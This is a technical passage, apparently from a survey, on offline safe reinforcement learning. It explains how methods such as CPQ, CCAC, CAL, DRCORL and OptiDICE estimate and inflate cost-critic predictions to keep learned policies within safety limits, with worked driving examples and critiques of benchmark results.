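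r + γ E[1(Q_c(s',a') ≤ κ) Q_r(s',a')], with a' drawn from π(·|s'),

where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy brakes or accelerates with equal probability in s'. Braking has a predicted reward of 50 and a predicted cost of 12, and accelerating has a predicted reward of 80 and a predicted cost of 45. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 30, the ordinary target would be 65.4. CPQ's target is 25.8, so the reward critic also learns to avoid routes that lead to accelerating.

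Finally, the policy maximises the same product, 1(Q_c ≤ κ) × Q_r, over the logged states, without a Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the usual objective, Q_r − λQ_c, worked badly with a cost critic distorted by the penalty. The indicator sets the product to zero for every flagged action, whether its predicted cost is 45 or 4,500.

One side effect of the indicator is that it applies the limit in every state, which is stricter than limiting the average across drives. Another is that when every action fails the test, as when a vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, all actions score zero, so the scores don't favor a light impact over a fatal one.

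Replacing a value with zero is also pessimistic only if rewards can't be negative, which CPQ's theory assumes. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the vehicle arrives, braking might have a value of −20, so a forbidden action with a value of zero would look better. The designer could add a constant to every reward, but if drives can end early, this also changes how much the policy gains from prolonging them.

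### How far the penalty raises an estimate

The size of the increase follows from the loss. For a critic stored as a table, the part of the loss that involves one pair is proportional to

π_β(a|s)(Q_c(s,a) − target)² − αν(a|s)Q_c(s,a).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q_c(s,a) = target + (α/2) × ν(a|s)/π_β(a|s).

Each round of training therefore adds a surcharge to the target, and the surcharge is largest for flagged actions that are rare in the log. The next round's targets contain the raised estimates. Once training settles, the critic Q̂_c satisfies

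Q̂_c = c + γP^πQ̂_c + (α/2)[ν/π_β].

The true cost satisfies the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other and solving for the difference gives

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2)(I − γP^π)⁻¹[ν/π_β].

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, so it sums the discounted surcharges along the policy's future path. The earlier formula for the critic's error sums residuals in the same way. In this one, the designer chooses the residuals, and their sign makes the critic overestimate cost.

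For example, an action might make up 2% of the recorded actions in its state and have a probability of 0.5 under ν, with a true cost of 10 and a limit of 30. The ratio ν/π_β is then 25, so the surcharge is 12.5α. Raising the estimate to the limit requires a surcharge of at least 20, and therefore an α of at least 1.6, ignoring increases from later steps. If the policy kept choosing equally unfamiliar actions forever, with γ = 0.99, the total increase would be 100 times as large and an α of 0.016 would be enough.

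### What the proof covers

Xu and colleagues use this formula to prove that a suitable α puts the predicted cost of every unfamiliar action at or above the limit. They call an action unfamiliar if π_β/ν is at most some small number ε, which is 0.04 in the example.

The theorem requires π_β to be above zero, so it covers actions that are rare in the log but not absent ones. For an absent action, the formula divides by zero. No squared error from the log balances the penalty, so the action's entry in a table would grow without limit. A neural network can't raise one entry in isolation, so the outcome depends on how it generalises and on when α stops growing. The theorem doesn't cover accelerating in s2, which no recorded driver did. CPQ may still handle it well, provided the policy samples the action and the autoencoder flags it.

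The proof also contains an error. To derive the required α, Xu and colleagues multiply an inequality by the matrix I − γP^π, on the grounds that all its entries are non-negative. That is true of its inverse, but I − γP^π can have negative entries. For example, if two state-action pairs always lead to each other, both off-diagonal entries are −0.99 at γ = 0.99.

A simpler argument repairs the result. Every term in the series for the inverse is non-negative and the first is I, so the total increase is at least the surcharge at the action itself. For an unfamiliar action, that surcharge is at least α/(2ε). It is therefore enough that

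α ≥ 2ε × max(κ − Q_c, 0),

with the largest value taken over the unfamiliar actions. In the example this gives 2 × 0.04 × 20 = 1.6, as before. A designer doesn't know the true cost Q_c, but since costs are never negative, an α of 2εκ always suffices. Here that is 2.4.

By a second theorem, the policy's predicted cost ends up within the limit. The true cost is then also within the limit, provided the critic never underestimates it. The formula rules out underestimates for a tabular critic computed with exact transition probabilities, but there is no such guarantee for a neural network trained on a finite log. The argument also requires at least one action in each state to pass the cost test.

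### How familiar actions become too expensive

Ideally, the penalty would leave familiar actions alone. In practice it reaches them in several ways.

Bootstrapping is one way the penalty can raise the predicted cost of familiar actions. Suppose the penalty adds 20 to the predicted cost of accelerating in s2, and the policy accelerates there half the time. The predicted cost of holding speed in s1, which thousands of drivers did safely, then rises by 0.99 × 0.5 × 20 = 9.9. The increase disappears if the policy learns to brake in s2, but until then it can push the predicted cost of a harmless action over the limit.

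The network also generalises within a single state, with a similar effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that raising the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions also raises it for familiar actions close to them. If every recorded driver braked in s2, some hard and some gently, the gentlest braking is closest to accelerating, so its predicted cost rises the most.

The autoencoder can also flag a familiar action by mistake. With α = 1.6, a flagged action that makes up half of the log and has a probability of 0.5 under ν gets a surcharge of 0.8. But if the mistake recurs at every step, the surcharges add up to 80 at γ = 0.99, far above a limit of 30. Xu and colleagues suspect such mistakes in their own results, where CPQ's cost was sometimes further below the limit than necessary.

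### CPQ's original experiment

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The cost at each step was the torque the robot applied to its joints, and the limit was meant to make the motors last longer. Each log had 2 million samples. Half came from a safe, low-reward policy trained with constrained policy optimisation to a limit of 30, and the rest came from a high-reward policy that broke the limit.

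CPQ stayed within the cost limit of 30 and earned more reward than Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR. It also did well when Xu and colleagues changed the limit. The BEAR version had one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data, and these rose alternately until the reward had little influence on the policy. Le and colleagues' method, which Xu and colleagues adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots because its value estimates for unfamiliar actions had large errors.

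This was a fairly easy test of a cost critic. Torque has a cost at almost every step, so the critic had plenty of examples to learn from, unlike a critic for rare accidents. Half of the data also came from a policy trained to the same limit used in the test. The comparison covers only the policies' reward and cost, so it doesn't show how accurate the critic was or how much of the success was due to the penalty rather than the indicator.

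### Judging actions against a cost budget

CPQ samples new actions only in logged states. In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that CPQ can still violate the cost limit when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Their method, CCAC, generates new states as well as new actions, and selects which to penalise based on danger rather than rarity.

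CCAC first gives every recorded step a cost budget. The budget starts at the drive's total cost and falls by the cost of each step. If a drive has a total cost of 6 and 2 of that comes in the first 50 steps, the budget after those steps is 4. The critics and the policy receive the budget as an input. When the finished policy runs, a person chooses the starting budget, and the policy becomes more cautious as it uses the budget up.

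Guo and colleagues call a state-action pair "out-of-distribution" for a given budget if taking the action would lead to a higher cost than the budget allows. "Over budget" would be a clearer name, because "out-of-distribution" usually means rare or absent in the data. Under their definition, a type of crash that appears a thousand times in the log is out-of-distribution, and a harmless manoeuvre that nobody tried is not.

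CCAC uses two networks to supply the over-budget pairs. A variational autoencoder generates a state and an action from a random code and a budget, and a classifier estimates whether a pair is over a given budget. CCAC labels the classifier's training data by comparing the remaining cost of each logged pair with a budget drawn at random from the log. If the rest of the drive accumulated a cost of 8, the pair is over a budget of 5 but within a budget of 10. The classifier also trains on slightly altered copies of logged pairs, which the autoencoder produces and which keep the labels of the originals.

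These labels can be wrong. They record what happened in one drive, so a reckless overtaking manoeuvre that succeeded by luck counts as within budget. The copies also share their originals' labels, which assumes that similar actions in similar states lead to similar costs. That assumption can fail at the entrance to a bend, where a small increase in speed can send a vehicle off the road.

The cost critic then minimises its Bellman error while keeping its average prediction for the generated over-budget pairs at or above a chosen level. Guo and colleagues suggest setting this level above the largest budget in the log. A multiplier enforces the constraint, much as α does in CPQ. Their theorem has the same form as that of Xu and colleagues, with the same gap for absent pairs and the same mistake about the matrix, which the same argument corrects. Unlike CPQ, CCAC uses the raised critic in an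 ordinary Lagrangian policy update, with a multiplier that varies with the budget.

The overestimate is all the more necessary because the policy's constraint compares the critic's prediction of discounted cost with a budget for undiscounted cost. As with the benchmark's limits, the two differ by about a factor of ten when costs are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99. Even with a perfectly accurate critic, a policy could then incur about ten times its budgeted cost and still satisfy the constraint.

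### How much CCAC's tests establish

Guo and colleagues checked whether the critic had learned what they intended. For several budgets, they averaged its predictions over logged pairs within the budget and over generated pairs that the classifier had flagged. The average was below the threshold for the logged pairs and above it for the generated pairs. Since the training constraint directly requires a high average for the generated pairs, this mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. They did not compare the predictions with the costs measured in simulated runs, whereas the studies of online critics did.

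The ablation is more informative. It varied the source of the over-budget pairs, on tasks where robots run between boundaries or move in circles:

- With generated pairs alone, which is the standard version, CCAC performed about as well as with generated and logged pairs together.
- Logged pairs alone brought only a limited benefit.
- Removing the autoencoder and classifier led to a substantial increase in cost and a moderate drop in reward.

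So the generated pairs contributed something that the log alone did not. However, on the paper's nine tasks, between 71% and 95% of the recorded trajectories exceeded the budget used for testing, which gave the classifier many examples of danger. In a log without violations, every budget is zero, so no pair is over budget and the classifier has nothing to flag. This probably explains much of CCAC's poor safety on the accident-free logs of Xue and colleagues.

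The amount of logged data mattered less. When Guo and colleagues trained CCAC on a random quarter of the data for six tasks, its average normalised cost rose from 0.30 to 0.66 and its reward fell from 0.91 to 0.84. It exceeded the cost limit on one task, by 10%.

It is less clear how well CCAC handles actions that are unfamiliar in the usual sense. Its autoencoder learns to produce pairs like those in the log, so if every driver braked in s2, it will rarely produce a vehicle accelerating there. Guo and colleagues argue that overestimating cost indirectly keeps the policy near the data. To test this, they replaced the reward critic with one from implicit Q-learning, which learns without evaluating actions outside the log. Over five tasks, average reward fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and average cost from 0.47 to 0.43. If unfamiliar actions had been corrupting the original reward critic, the replacement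 should have helped more. But both versions used the same cost critic, whose targets still included its estimates for the policy's own actions, and the test doesn't show that those estimates were right.

### Flagging danger earlier

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) penalise both over-budget pairs and unfamiliar ones. Their method, FASP, keeps most of CCAC's design but changes the labels. It scores each recorded pair by the worst violation in the steps that follow, multiplied by 0.95 for every step of delay. With the standard threshold of 0.5, a pair counts as unsafe if a violation with a cost of 1 follows within about 14 steps. The label can therefore mark an infeasible state before the violation happens, but it also marks states from which a better driver could have recovered.

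To find unfamiliar pairs, FASP generates candidates by giving its autoencoder budgets and danger scores slightly outside the range in the log. It then encodes and decodes each candidate. If the reconstruction differs from the candidate by more than almost all logged pairs differ from their own reconstructions, FASP treats the candidate as unfamiliar.

FASP raises the predicted cost of both kinds of pair and lowers their predicted reward, in case a very high reward outweighs the cost. The paper's formula for the reward critic has a sign error that would raise the reward, but it is clear from the text that the reward should be lowered. On nine benchmark tasks, FASP's average normalised cost was 0.08 and its average reward was 0.72. No task had a cost above 0.21, so the policies left most of their allowance unused.

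Tao and colleagues also varied the threshold on three tasks. A lower threshold flags violations that are further away.

| Task and measure | 1 step of warning (threshold 0.95) | 6 steps (0.75) | 14 steps (0.50) | 24 steps (0.30) | 45 steps (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle, reward | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| CarCircle, normalised cost | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PointGoal2, reward | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
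| PointGoal2, normalised cost | 4.50 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| AntVelocity, reward | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| AntVelocity, normalised cost | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one step of warning, all three policies broke the limit by a wide margin. At the lowest threshold, which gives 45 steps of warning, the AntVelocity policy was perfectly safe but earned no reward. (The paper lists 32 steps for this threshold, but its discount factor gives 45.) The best threshold also differed between tasks. CarCircle kept nearly all its reward with six steps of warning, while the other two needed 14 to become safe. Someone with only a log would have to choose the threshold without results like these.

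Tao and colleagues ask how important it is to detect unfamiliar pairs, but their experiments vary the threshold and the amount of data without removing the new detection step. The results therefore don't show how much that step contributes.

### Aiming for the true cost instead of the limit

CPQ raises the predicted cost of every flagged action above the limit, even if the action is safe. Guan, Chen and colleagues, in *VOCE*, aim only for an estimate that is at least the true cost. For an unfamiliar action with a true cost of 10, the estimate then needs to rise only enough to cover the critic's possible error, and the policy can still choose the action if the raised estimate is below the limit of 30.

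Their theorem accounts for sampling error, which the proofs for CPQ and CCAC leave out. If the log contains n examples of a pair, the surcharge there must be at least

C × c_max / ((1 − γ)√n),

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step and C is a constant that depends on the environment and the required confidence. A pair with 400 examples needs a tenth of the surcharge of a pair with four. A pair with none would need an infinite one, so this theorem too stops at the edge of the data. Familiar pairs also have some sampling error, so to guarantee that no estimate is too low, the penalty has to reach every pair in the log. That conflicts with the aim of penalising only unfamiliar actions.

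VOCE also changes the policy update. For each state, it computes an improved distribution of actions, proportional to

π(a|s) × exp((Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a))/η),

and then trains the policy network to imitate it. The number η controls how far the new distribution can move from the current policy. An action with a low probability under the policy stays unlikely unless its estimated advantage is large. A badly underestimated cost can still provide that advantage, which is why Guan and colleagues pair the update with a raised cost critic and a lowered reward critic.

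*POCE*, a later method by Guan, Shen and colleagues, replaces the open-ended penalty with a capped one. It sets the target for each unfamiliar action to the highest predicted cost among the actions the behaviour policy would take in the same state. This prevents estimates from growing indefinitely, but it works only if the recorded behaviour includes something dangerous. If the drivers in s2 braked either hard or gently, with predicted costs of 3 and 5, accelerating gets a predicted cost of 5. Its true cost is 20, but the policy could still choose it under a cost limit of 10.

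## Using disagreement between critics as a safety margin

CPQ and similar methods need a separate model to flag unfamiliar actions. A group of cost critics can give a similar warning without one. If several critics trained on the same log predict very different costs for an action, the log probably doesn't contain enough data to determine that action's cost. The designer can then add a margin to the cost estimate in proportion to the disagreement.

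### The upper confidence bound

Wu and colleagues train E cost critics that differ only in their random starting weights. In place of a single estimate, they use an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB(s,a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation,

where k sets the degree of caution.

Suppose three critics predict costs of 6, 8 and 13 for accelerating into a bend, and the limit is 10. The average is 9, so the action would pass on the average alone. The standard deviation is 2.9, so with k = 1 the bound is 9 + 2.9 = 11.9 and the action fails, as it would for any k above 0.34. If the estimates had been 8.8, 9 and 9.2, the bound with k = 1 would be about 9.2 and the action would still pass.

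The bound also offsets the bias that comes from choosing actions by their estimated cost. In the earlier example, a policy picks the lowest estimate among ten equally dangerous actions, and a single critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by 1.54 standard deviations of its error. Averaging four critics with independent errors halves this to 0.77. If the policy chooses by the upper bound instead, the bound underestimates the cost by about 0.4 with k = 0.5 and 0.1 with k = 1, and overestimates it by about 0.4 with k = 2.

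Real critics' errors are correlated. If half the variance of each critic's error is common to all four, setting k = 1 leaves an underestimate of about 0.7, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error and the disagreement between critics doesn't include it.

### When critics agree on a wrong value

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using ensembles, which is that critics predict similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce. Away from the recorded state-action pairs, the critics' predictions still depend partly on their starting weights.

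*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives an exact formula for the disagreement between infinitely wide networks trained on reward. The formula depends on the starting weights and on the similarity between recorded state-action pairs and the pairs being evaluated, but not on the recorded rewards. For cost critics, this means the disagreement would be the same whether leaving the road had a recorded cost of 20 or 20,000. In this idealised case, disagreement measures how far an action is from the data, not how dangerous it might be.

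This margin can easily be too small. In s2, where every recorded driver braked, three critics might predict costs of 1, 2 and 3 for accelerating. With k = 2 the bound is 3.6, but the true cost is 20. For the bound to reach even the limit of 10, k would have to be almost 10. The critics have the same architecture, so they tend to generalise from braking to accelerating in similar ways, and none of them was trained on an example of the crash.

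The bound also can't distinguish road A from road B, because their logs are identical. If a log contains no violations, the critics can all predict zero cost, which leaves no disagreement to use as a safety margin.

### Why each critic needs its own target

Many algorithms train all their critics towards one shared, pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can turn the margin into its opposite.

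Whether the safety margin can become negative depends on when the algorithm measures the critics' disagreement. With separate targets, each critic carries its own errors back through the Bellman updates, and the algorithm measures the disagreement at the end. A standard deviation is never negative, so the margin never lowers a cost estimate. With a shared target, the algorithm measures the disagreement first and then carries the margins back, and generalisation between state-action pairs can give some of them a negative weight. If the margins at two pairs are 1 and 4, and their weights are 1 and −0.5, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, which lowers a cost critic's estimate by 1.

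They simulated small random environments with linear critics and five recorded episodes of five steps each to see how easily this happens. The shared target produced at least one optimistic adjustment in 221 of 1,000 runs.

The MSG method gives each reward critic a separate network and a separate target. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on difficult maze tasks. Substitutes that used less computation than separate networks did well on simple tasks but failed on harder ones, so a reliable ensemble needs separate networks, which take several times as much computation to train as a single critic.

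### Choosing the size of the margin

The right k depends on the scale of the disagreement, which varies between tasks. Upadhyay (2026) notes in *UNIQ* that a disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one environment and small in another. His method, which learns from reward alone, sets aside part of the log and computes the absolute Bellman residual, |r + γV(s') − V(s)|, for each transition in it, where V(s) is the predicted reward from state s onwards. It then divides the disagreement by a high percentile of those residuals. This step comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error bounds without assuming a particular distribution.

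In tests on simulated robots, removing the rescaling cut the score on one Hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. Upadhyay also varied the weight on the raw disagreement. A weight of 1 scored 77.4 on a Walker2d dataset but 13.7 on the Hopper one, and he concludes that no single weight suits every task. But a weight of zero scored 82.5 and 58.1, so the margin lowered the score on both datasets. Each figure comes from one training run, and the full method scored 101.6 on the Hopper dataset in the main results, so small differences here mean little.

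Held-out transitions can't calibrate the margin for untried actions, because they come from the same log as the training data. On the winding road, the residual for holding speed in s1 was zero, but the cost estimate was too low by 17.8. Upadhyay describes the rescaling as global and does not claim a guarantee for each state.

### CAL and the steadier multiplier

Wu and colleagues built the upper bound into an algorithm called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). It uses soft actor-critic with four or six cost critics, each with its own target, and usually sets k to 0.5. The bound replaces the ordinary cost estimate both in the policy's objective and in the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ.

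Disagreement fluctuates during training, and each fluctuation moves the bound across the limit or back. CAL therefore adds a quadratic penalty to the objective, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian method. Its effect is to replace λ in the policy update with

λ' = max(0, λ + w(Q_UCB − κ)),

where Q_UCB is averaged over states, κ is the cost limit and w is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, w = 10 and a limit of 10, a bound of 10.2 immediately raises the weight on cost to 3, and a bound of 9.95 lowers it to 0.5. The ordinary multiplier would take many updates to move that far. The extra term does much the same job as the proportional term in the PID method.

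Wu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough w, the policy and the multiplier change more and more slowly near a locally optimal policy. Removing the term caused severe swings in reward and cost, and making it too large made reward grow more slowly.

Raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high limited the reward. With k = 0, the policy never settled within the cost limit on two of the navigation tasks. Adding critics also tended to lower the cost, though the benefit was small except on a harder task.

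On simulated navigation and speed-limited running, CAL needed fewer samples than the other off-policy methods to reach a given reward, and it violated the limit less often. It roughly matched the best on-policy methods with far less data. However, on a navigation task where costs are rare, which is where a safety margin matters most, the upper bound did not exceed the measured cost early in training, although it did on Hopper. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs.

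### The advertising test

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a live advertising platform. The policy scaled the bids placed for 47,244 advertisers to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. Over four weeks the platform produced 204.8 million bidding records. The algorithm could update the policy only between weeks.

In the fourth week, CAL's total payments were 226 on a normalised scale, with a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 96 and 19.5% for the next best method. The platform disguised the real amounts, and the lowest payment in the published table is exactly zero, so the ratio of 226 to 96 may not match the ratio of the actual payments. The constraint was also unusual because it compared predicted payments with predicted revenue, and was always violated at the start of the day until revenue came in.

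This test is closer to offline learning than the simulations are, because each policy had to work for a week without correction. But 51.2 million new records still arrived every week.

### Why the margin shrinks online

CAL becomes less conservative as its critics' estimates move closer together. When the policy settles near a good solution, the vehicle keeps collecting data there, and the estimates converge on the true cost. The disagreement then shrinks, and the bound falls towards the true cost. Wu and colleagues observed both changes in their experiments. For example, an action with a true cost of 8 and a margin of 4 fails a limit of 10 at first, but passes once the margin has fallen below 2.

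An offline learner gets no such data, so if the margin wrongly excludes a safe action, nothing in the log will correct the error. Further training may still reduce the disagreement between critics, but without any new evidence about the action. Wu and colleagues leave the fully offline case to future work.

### DRCORL: the bound without new data

Guo and colleagues use the same bound offline in DRCORL, the method they introduced in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. DRCORL has four cost critics and sets k to 2, so the bound is always at or above the highest individual estimate.

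DRCORL uses the bound to decide what each update should do:

- If the bound is well below the limit, the update increases reward.
- If it is well above the limit, the update reduces cost.
- Near the limit, the update combines the two directions. Where they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

The algorithm averages the critics' predictions over logged states, then multiplies by (1 − γ) times the episode length to convert discounted cost into an estimate of episode cost. For 1,000-step episodes at γ = 0.99, this multiplies the prediction by ten and removes most of the mismatch with the benchmark's undiscounted limits. But the estimate assumes that the logged states resemble the policy's starting states. The check covers unfamiliar actions in familiar states and can miss danger in states that only the new policy reaches.

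Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four speed-limited running tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with a cost limit of 10. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost in brackets.

| Task | DRCORL | CPQ | BCQ-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (0.89) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (8.40) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.71 (14.7) | 1.06 (63.94) |
| Hopper | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.81 (14.92) |
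| Walker2d | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.07) |

Of the seven methods compared, only DRCORL stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks. It's hard to say how much the bound contributed, because DRCORL also penalises low cost estimates for the policy's own actions and keeps the policy close to a diffusion model (a type of generative network) trained to imitate the recorded behaviour. The paper varies the cost limit and the strength of the imitation, but never removes the bound or changes k. The tasks are also fairly easy for a cost critic, since exceeding the speed limit incurs a cost immediately.

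### COX-Q: discarding the lowest predictions

A critic can predict a distribution of possible costs instead of a single average. In COX-Q, Li and colleagues train five such critics, each of which outputs 25 or 32 quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the cost that nine drives in ten stay at or below. The method pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics, and can discard the lowest before forming the training target. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12, discarding the two zeros raises the average from 4 to 6.

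On the speed-limited running tasks, COX-Q quickly reached test costs near zero with high reward, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to the discarding step. A separate rule restricts how far the agent explores when the predicted cost is near the limit, and this kept costs under control during data collection.

COX-Q discarded cost quantiles only in the running tasks. In navigation, where costs are rare, discarding too many could hold back learning, so COX-Q kept them all and used an upper bound on cost instead. It also kept them all in a driving simulator, where its results were most striking. Over 2,000 test drives through an intersection, it had 12 collisions, against 23 for CAL. At a T-junction it had 21, against 36. Those results come from one training run per method and don't show whether discarding quantiles helps. CAL had fewer accidents than COX-Q while collecting its training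 data.

Li and colleagues see a weakness in the pooling. Because all the critics learn from the same mixture, they may become too similar near unfamiliar actions, where their disagreement should be largest.

### MICE: remembering dangerous states

Gao and colleagues raise the cost near known dangers instead of measuring disagreement. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It then compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory and adds an extra cost of

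√(Σ 0.001/(l² + 0.001)),

where l is the distance to each neighbour. Before normalisation, ten neighbours at a distance of 0 give an extra cost of 3.2, ten at 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at 1 give only 0.1. The effect is therefore very local.

The weight β on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates cost and falls when the critic overestimates it. The update formula also multiplies β by γ^n at the nth update, so the extra cost eventually fades even if the critic still underestimates cost.

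Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with six training runs each. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the earlier methods, at a similar or higher reward in most cases. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and measured cost also moved towards zero.

MICE would face two obstacles offline. Setting β requires running the current policy to measure its cost. The memory also contains only dangers already encountered, so it would be empty for roads A and B. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from logged data when unsafe experience is expensive to collect, but they do not test this in their experiments.

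### Ignorance and bad luck

Disagreement between critics is meant to account for uncertainty caused by limited data. Bad luck requires a different kind of caution because it remains however much data the designer has. In the earlier example, braking in s2 causes a skid one time in twenty. If a skid has a cost of 20 and braking otherwise has no cost, the average cost is 1. With thousands of recorded examples, every critic will predict about 1 and the ensemble's margin will be close to zero, even though one drive in twenty will still end in a skid.

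The usual measure of bad luck is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Half of the worst 10% of these drives are skids and half are safe, so the CVaR at that level is 10. Under a limit of 5, braking passes on average cost but fails on CVaR, and more data would not change either result.

A designer who cares only about average cost does not need CVaR, but does need a margin for error in the critic's estimate of that average, which may be wrong. CVaR does not provide this margin. For the untried action of accelerating in s2, a critic might predict costs that are all close to 2. The CVaR would then also be about 2, although the vehicle always crashes at a cost of 20. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) point out, for reward, that learning the full distribution of outcomes does not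 account for the error in estimating it.

Practical methods often fail to separate ignorance from randomness in the environment. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ensembles commonly mix the two. COX-Q's discarding step also mixes them, because it removes low values whether they come from one mistaken critic or from drives that really would turn out well by luck. Upadhyay measures the disagreement between critics trained for the same purpose separately from the gap between critics trained to predict high and middling returns, and only the disagreement affects his margin.

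A method can also apply both kinds of caution in turn. Ma and colleagues first lower every quantile of the predicted reward for unfamiliar actions, then choose actions by the CVaR of the adjusted distribution. The equivalent for cost would raise every quantile and then average the highest ones. In the example, if the critic's distribution for accelerating is centred on 2 and raising the quantiles adds 9, the CVaR becomes about 11 and the action exceeds a limit of 10.

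The proof assumes that the log contains every action in every recorded state, so it does not cover accelerating in s2. In experiments, the method learned to avoid risk on two robot navigation tasks even though the logs came entirely from an agent that ignored risk. The comparison methods failed on both tasks.

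## Reweighting the data to match the learned policy

Penalties and safety margins both adjust a critic's cost estimates for untried actions. Distribution correction avoids those estimates by using only the costs in the log, weighted so that the data resembles what the new policy would do.

The weight is the density ratio d^π(s,a)/d_D(s,a), or w(s,a) for short. The policy's average cost per step is then

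E_log[w(s,a) c(s,a)],

where E_log averages over the logged pairs. Suppose 10% of the recorded steps are risky and cost 5 each, and the rest cost nothing. If a new policy spends 40% of its time on the risky steps, their weight is 4 and the estimate is 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 2, which is correct.

Now suppose the policy still spends 40% of its time on the risky steps, but spends another 20% on a pair that has a cost of 50 and isn't in the log. The true average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 12. The weighted average is still 2, because it omits the 10 units that the unlogged pair adds.

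The weights in this case average 0.8 over the log instead of the expected 1, because the policy spends a fifth of its time where the log has no data. That shortfall is the one clue to the missing data, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would remove it while raising the estimate only to 2.5.

### Estimating the weights

The log doesn't reveal how often a new policy would visit each pair, so an algorithm has to estimate w. *DualDICE* (2019) does this from logged transitions without knowing the behaviour policy. It trains an auxiliary function ν(s,a) to minimise

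½E_log[(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')])²] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0,a_0)],

where the policy supplies the actions a' and a_0. Write x(s,a) for the difference inside the square. Adding up x along the policy's path cancels everything except the first ν, much as the residuals added up in the earlier formula for a critic's error. The second term therefore equals the average of x over d^π, and each pair contributes

½d_D x² − d^π x.

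This is smallest when x = d^π/d_D, which is the weight.

The method needs no cost critic, but it still evaluates a learned function at the policy's actions. If the data doesn't include one of those actions, d_D is zero there, the squared term disappears, and x can grow without limit when it is stored as a table. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) points out that such estimators assume a fixed policy and data with sufficient coverage. A policy in training may choose actions very different from those in the data.

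### OptiDICE

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, removed the policy's actions from the calculation. Their method searches directly for the best visitation distribution d and derives a policy from it afterwards. For reward alone, the problem is to

maximise E_d[r(s,a)] − αE_log[f(d(s,a)/d_D(s,a))],

subject to the following condition in every state s:

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ d(s̄,ā)P(s|s̄,ā).

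Here p_0 is the distribution of starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s̄,ā). This flow constraint requires the time spent in a state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that arrives from elsewhere. Without it, the solution could put all its weight on a fast straight and none on the bend that leads there.

The term with α is an f-divergence, which penalizes departures from the log. Here f is convex and equals zero when the ratio w is 1. If f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the penalty is α/2 × (E_log[w²] − 1). E_log[w²] is the square of the coverage coefficient C₂, so the penalty directly discourages distributions that the log covers poorly.

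To solve the problem, Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier ν(s) to the flow constraint in each state. After they collect terms, the objective becomes

(1 − γ)E[ν(s_0)] + E_log[w(s,a)e(s,a) − αf(w(s,a))],

where e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ν(s')] − ν(s).

The multiplier ν(s) acts like an estimate of the state's value, and e is the advantage of an action over that estimate. For a fixed ν, the best weight for each pair follows from setting the derivative with respect to w to zero:

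w(s,a) = max(0, (f')⁻¹(e(s,a)/α)).

For the quadratic f, the weight is max(0, 1 + e/α), where e is the action's advantage. With α = 2, an action with an advantage of 4 gets a weight of 3, one with −1 gets 0.5, and one with −3 gets 0. Substituting this formula back in leaves a single convex minimisation over ν.

OptiDICE's training objective for ν never involves an untried action. It needs only ν(s'), where s' is a next state recorded in the log, whereas an ordinary Bellman target needs Q(s',a'), where a' may be an action that was never tried. In practice, the method replaces the average over next states with the single recorded s', which biases the objective if the environment is random.

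On D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning from reward, OptiDICE beat all eight earlier methods on seven of 15 tasks. It scored 145 in a medium-sized maze, where the best earlier method scored 34, but only 22 on one Walker2d dataset, where the best earlier method scored 81.

### COptiDICE and the cost limit

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, added a limit on the average cost per step:

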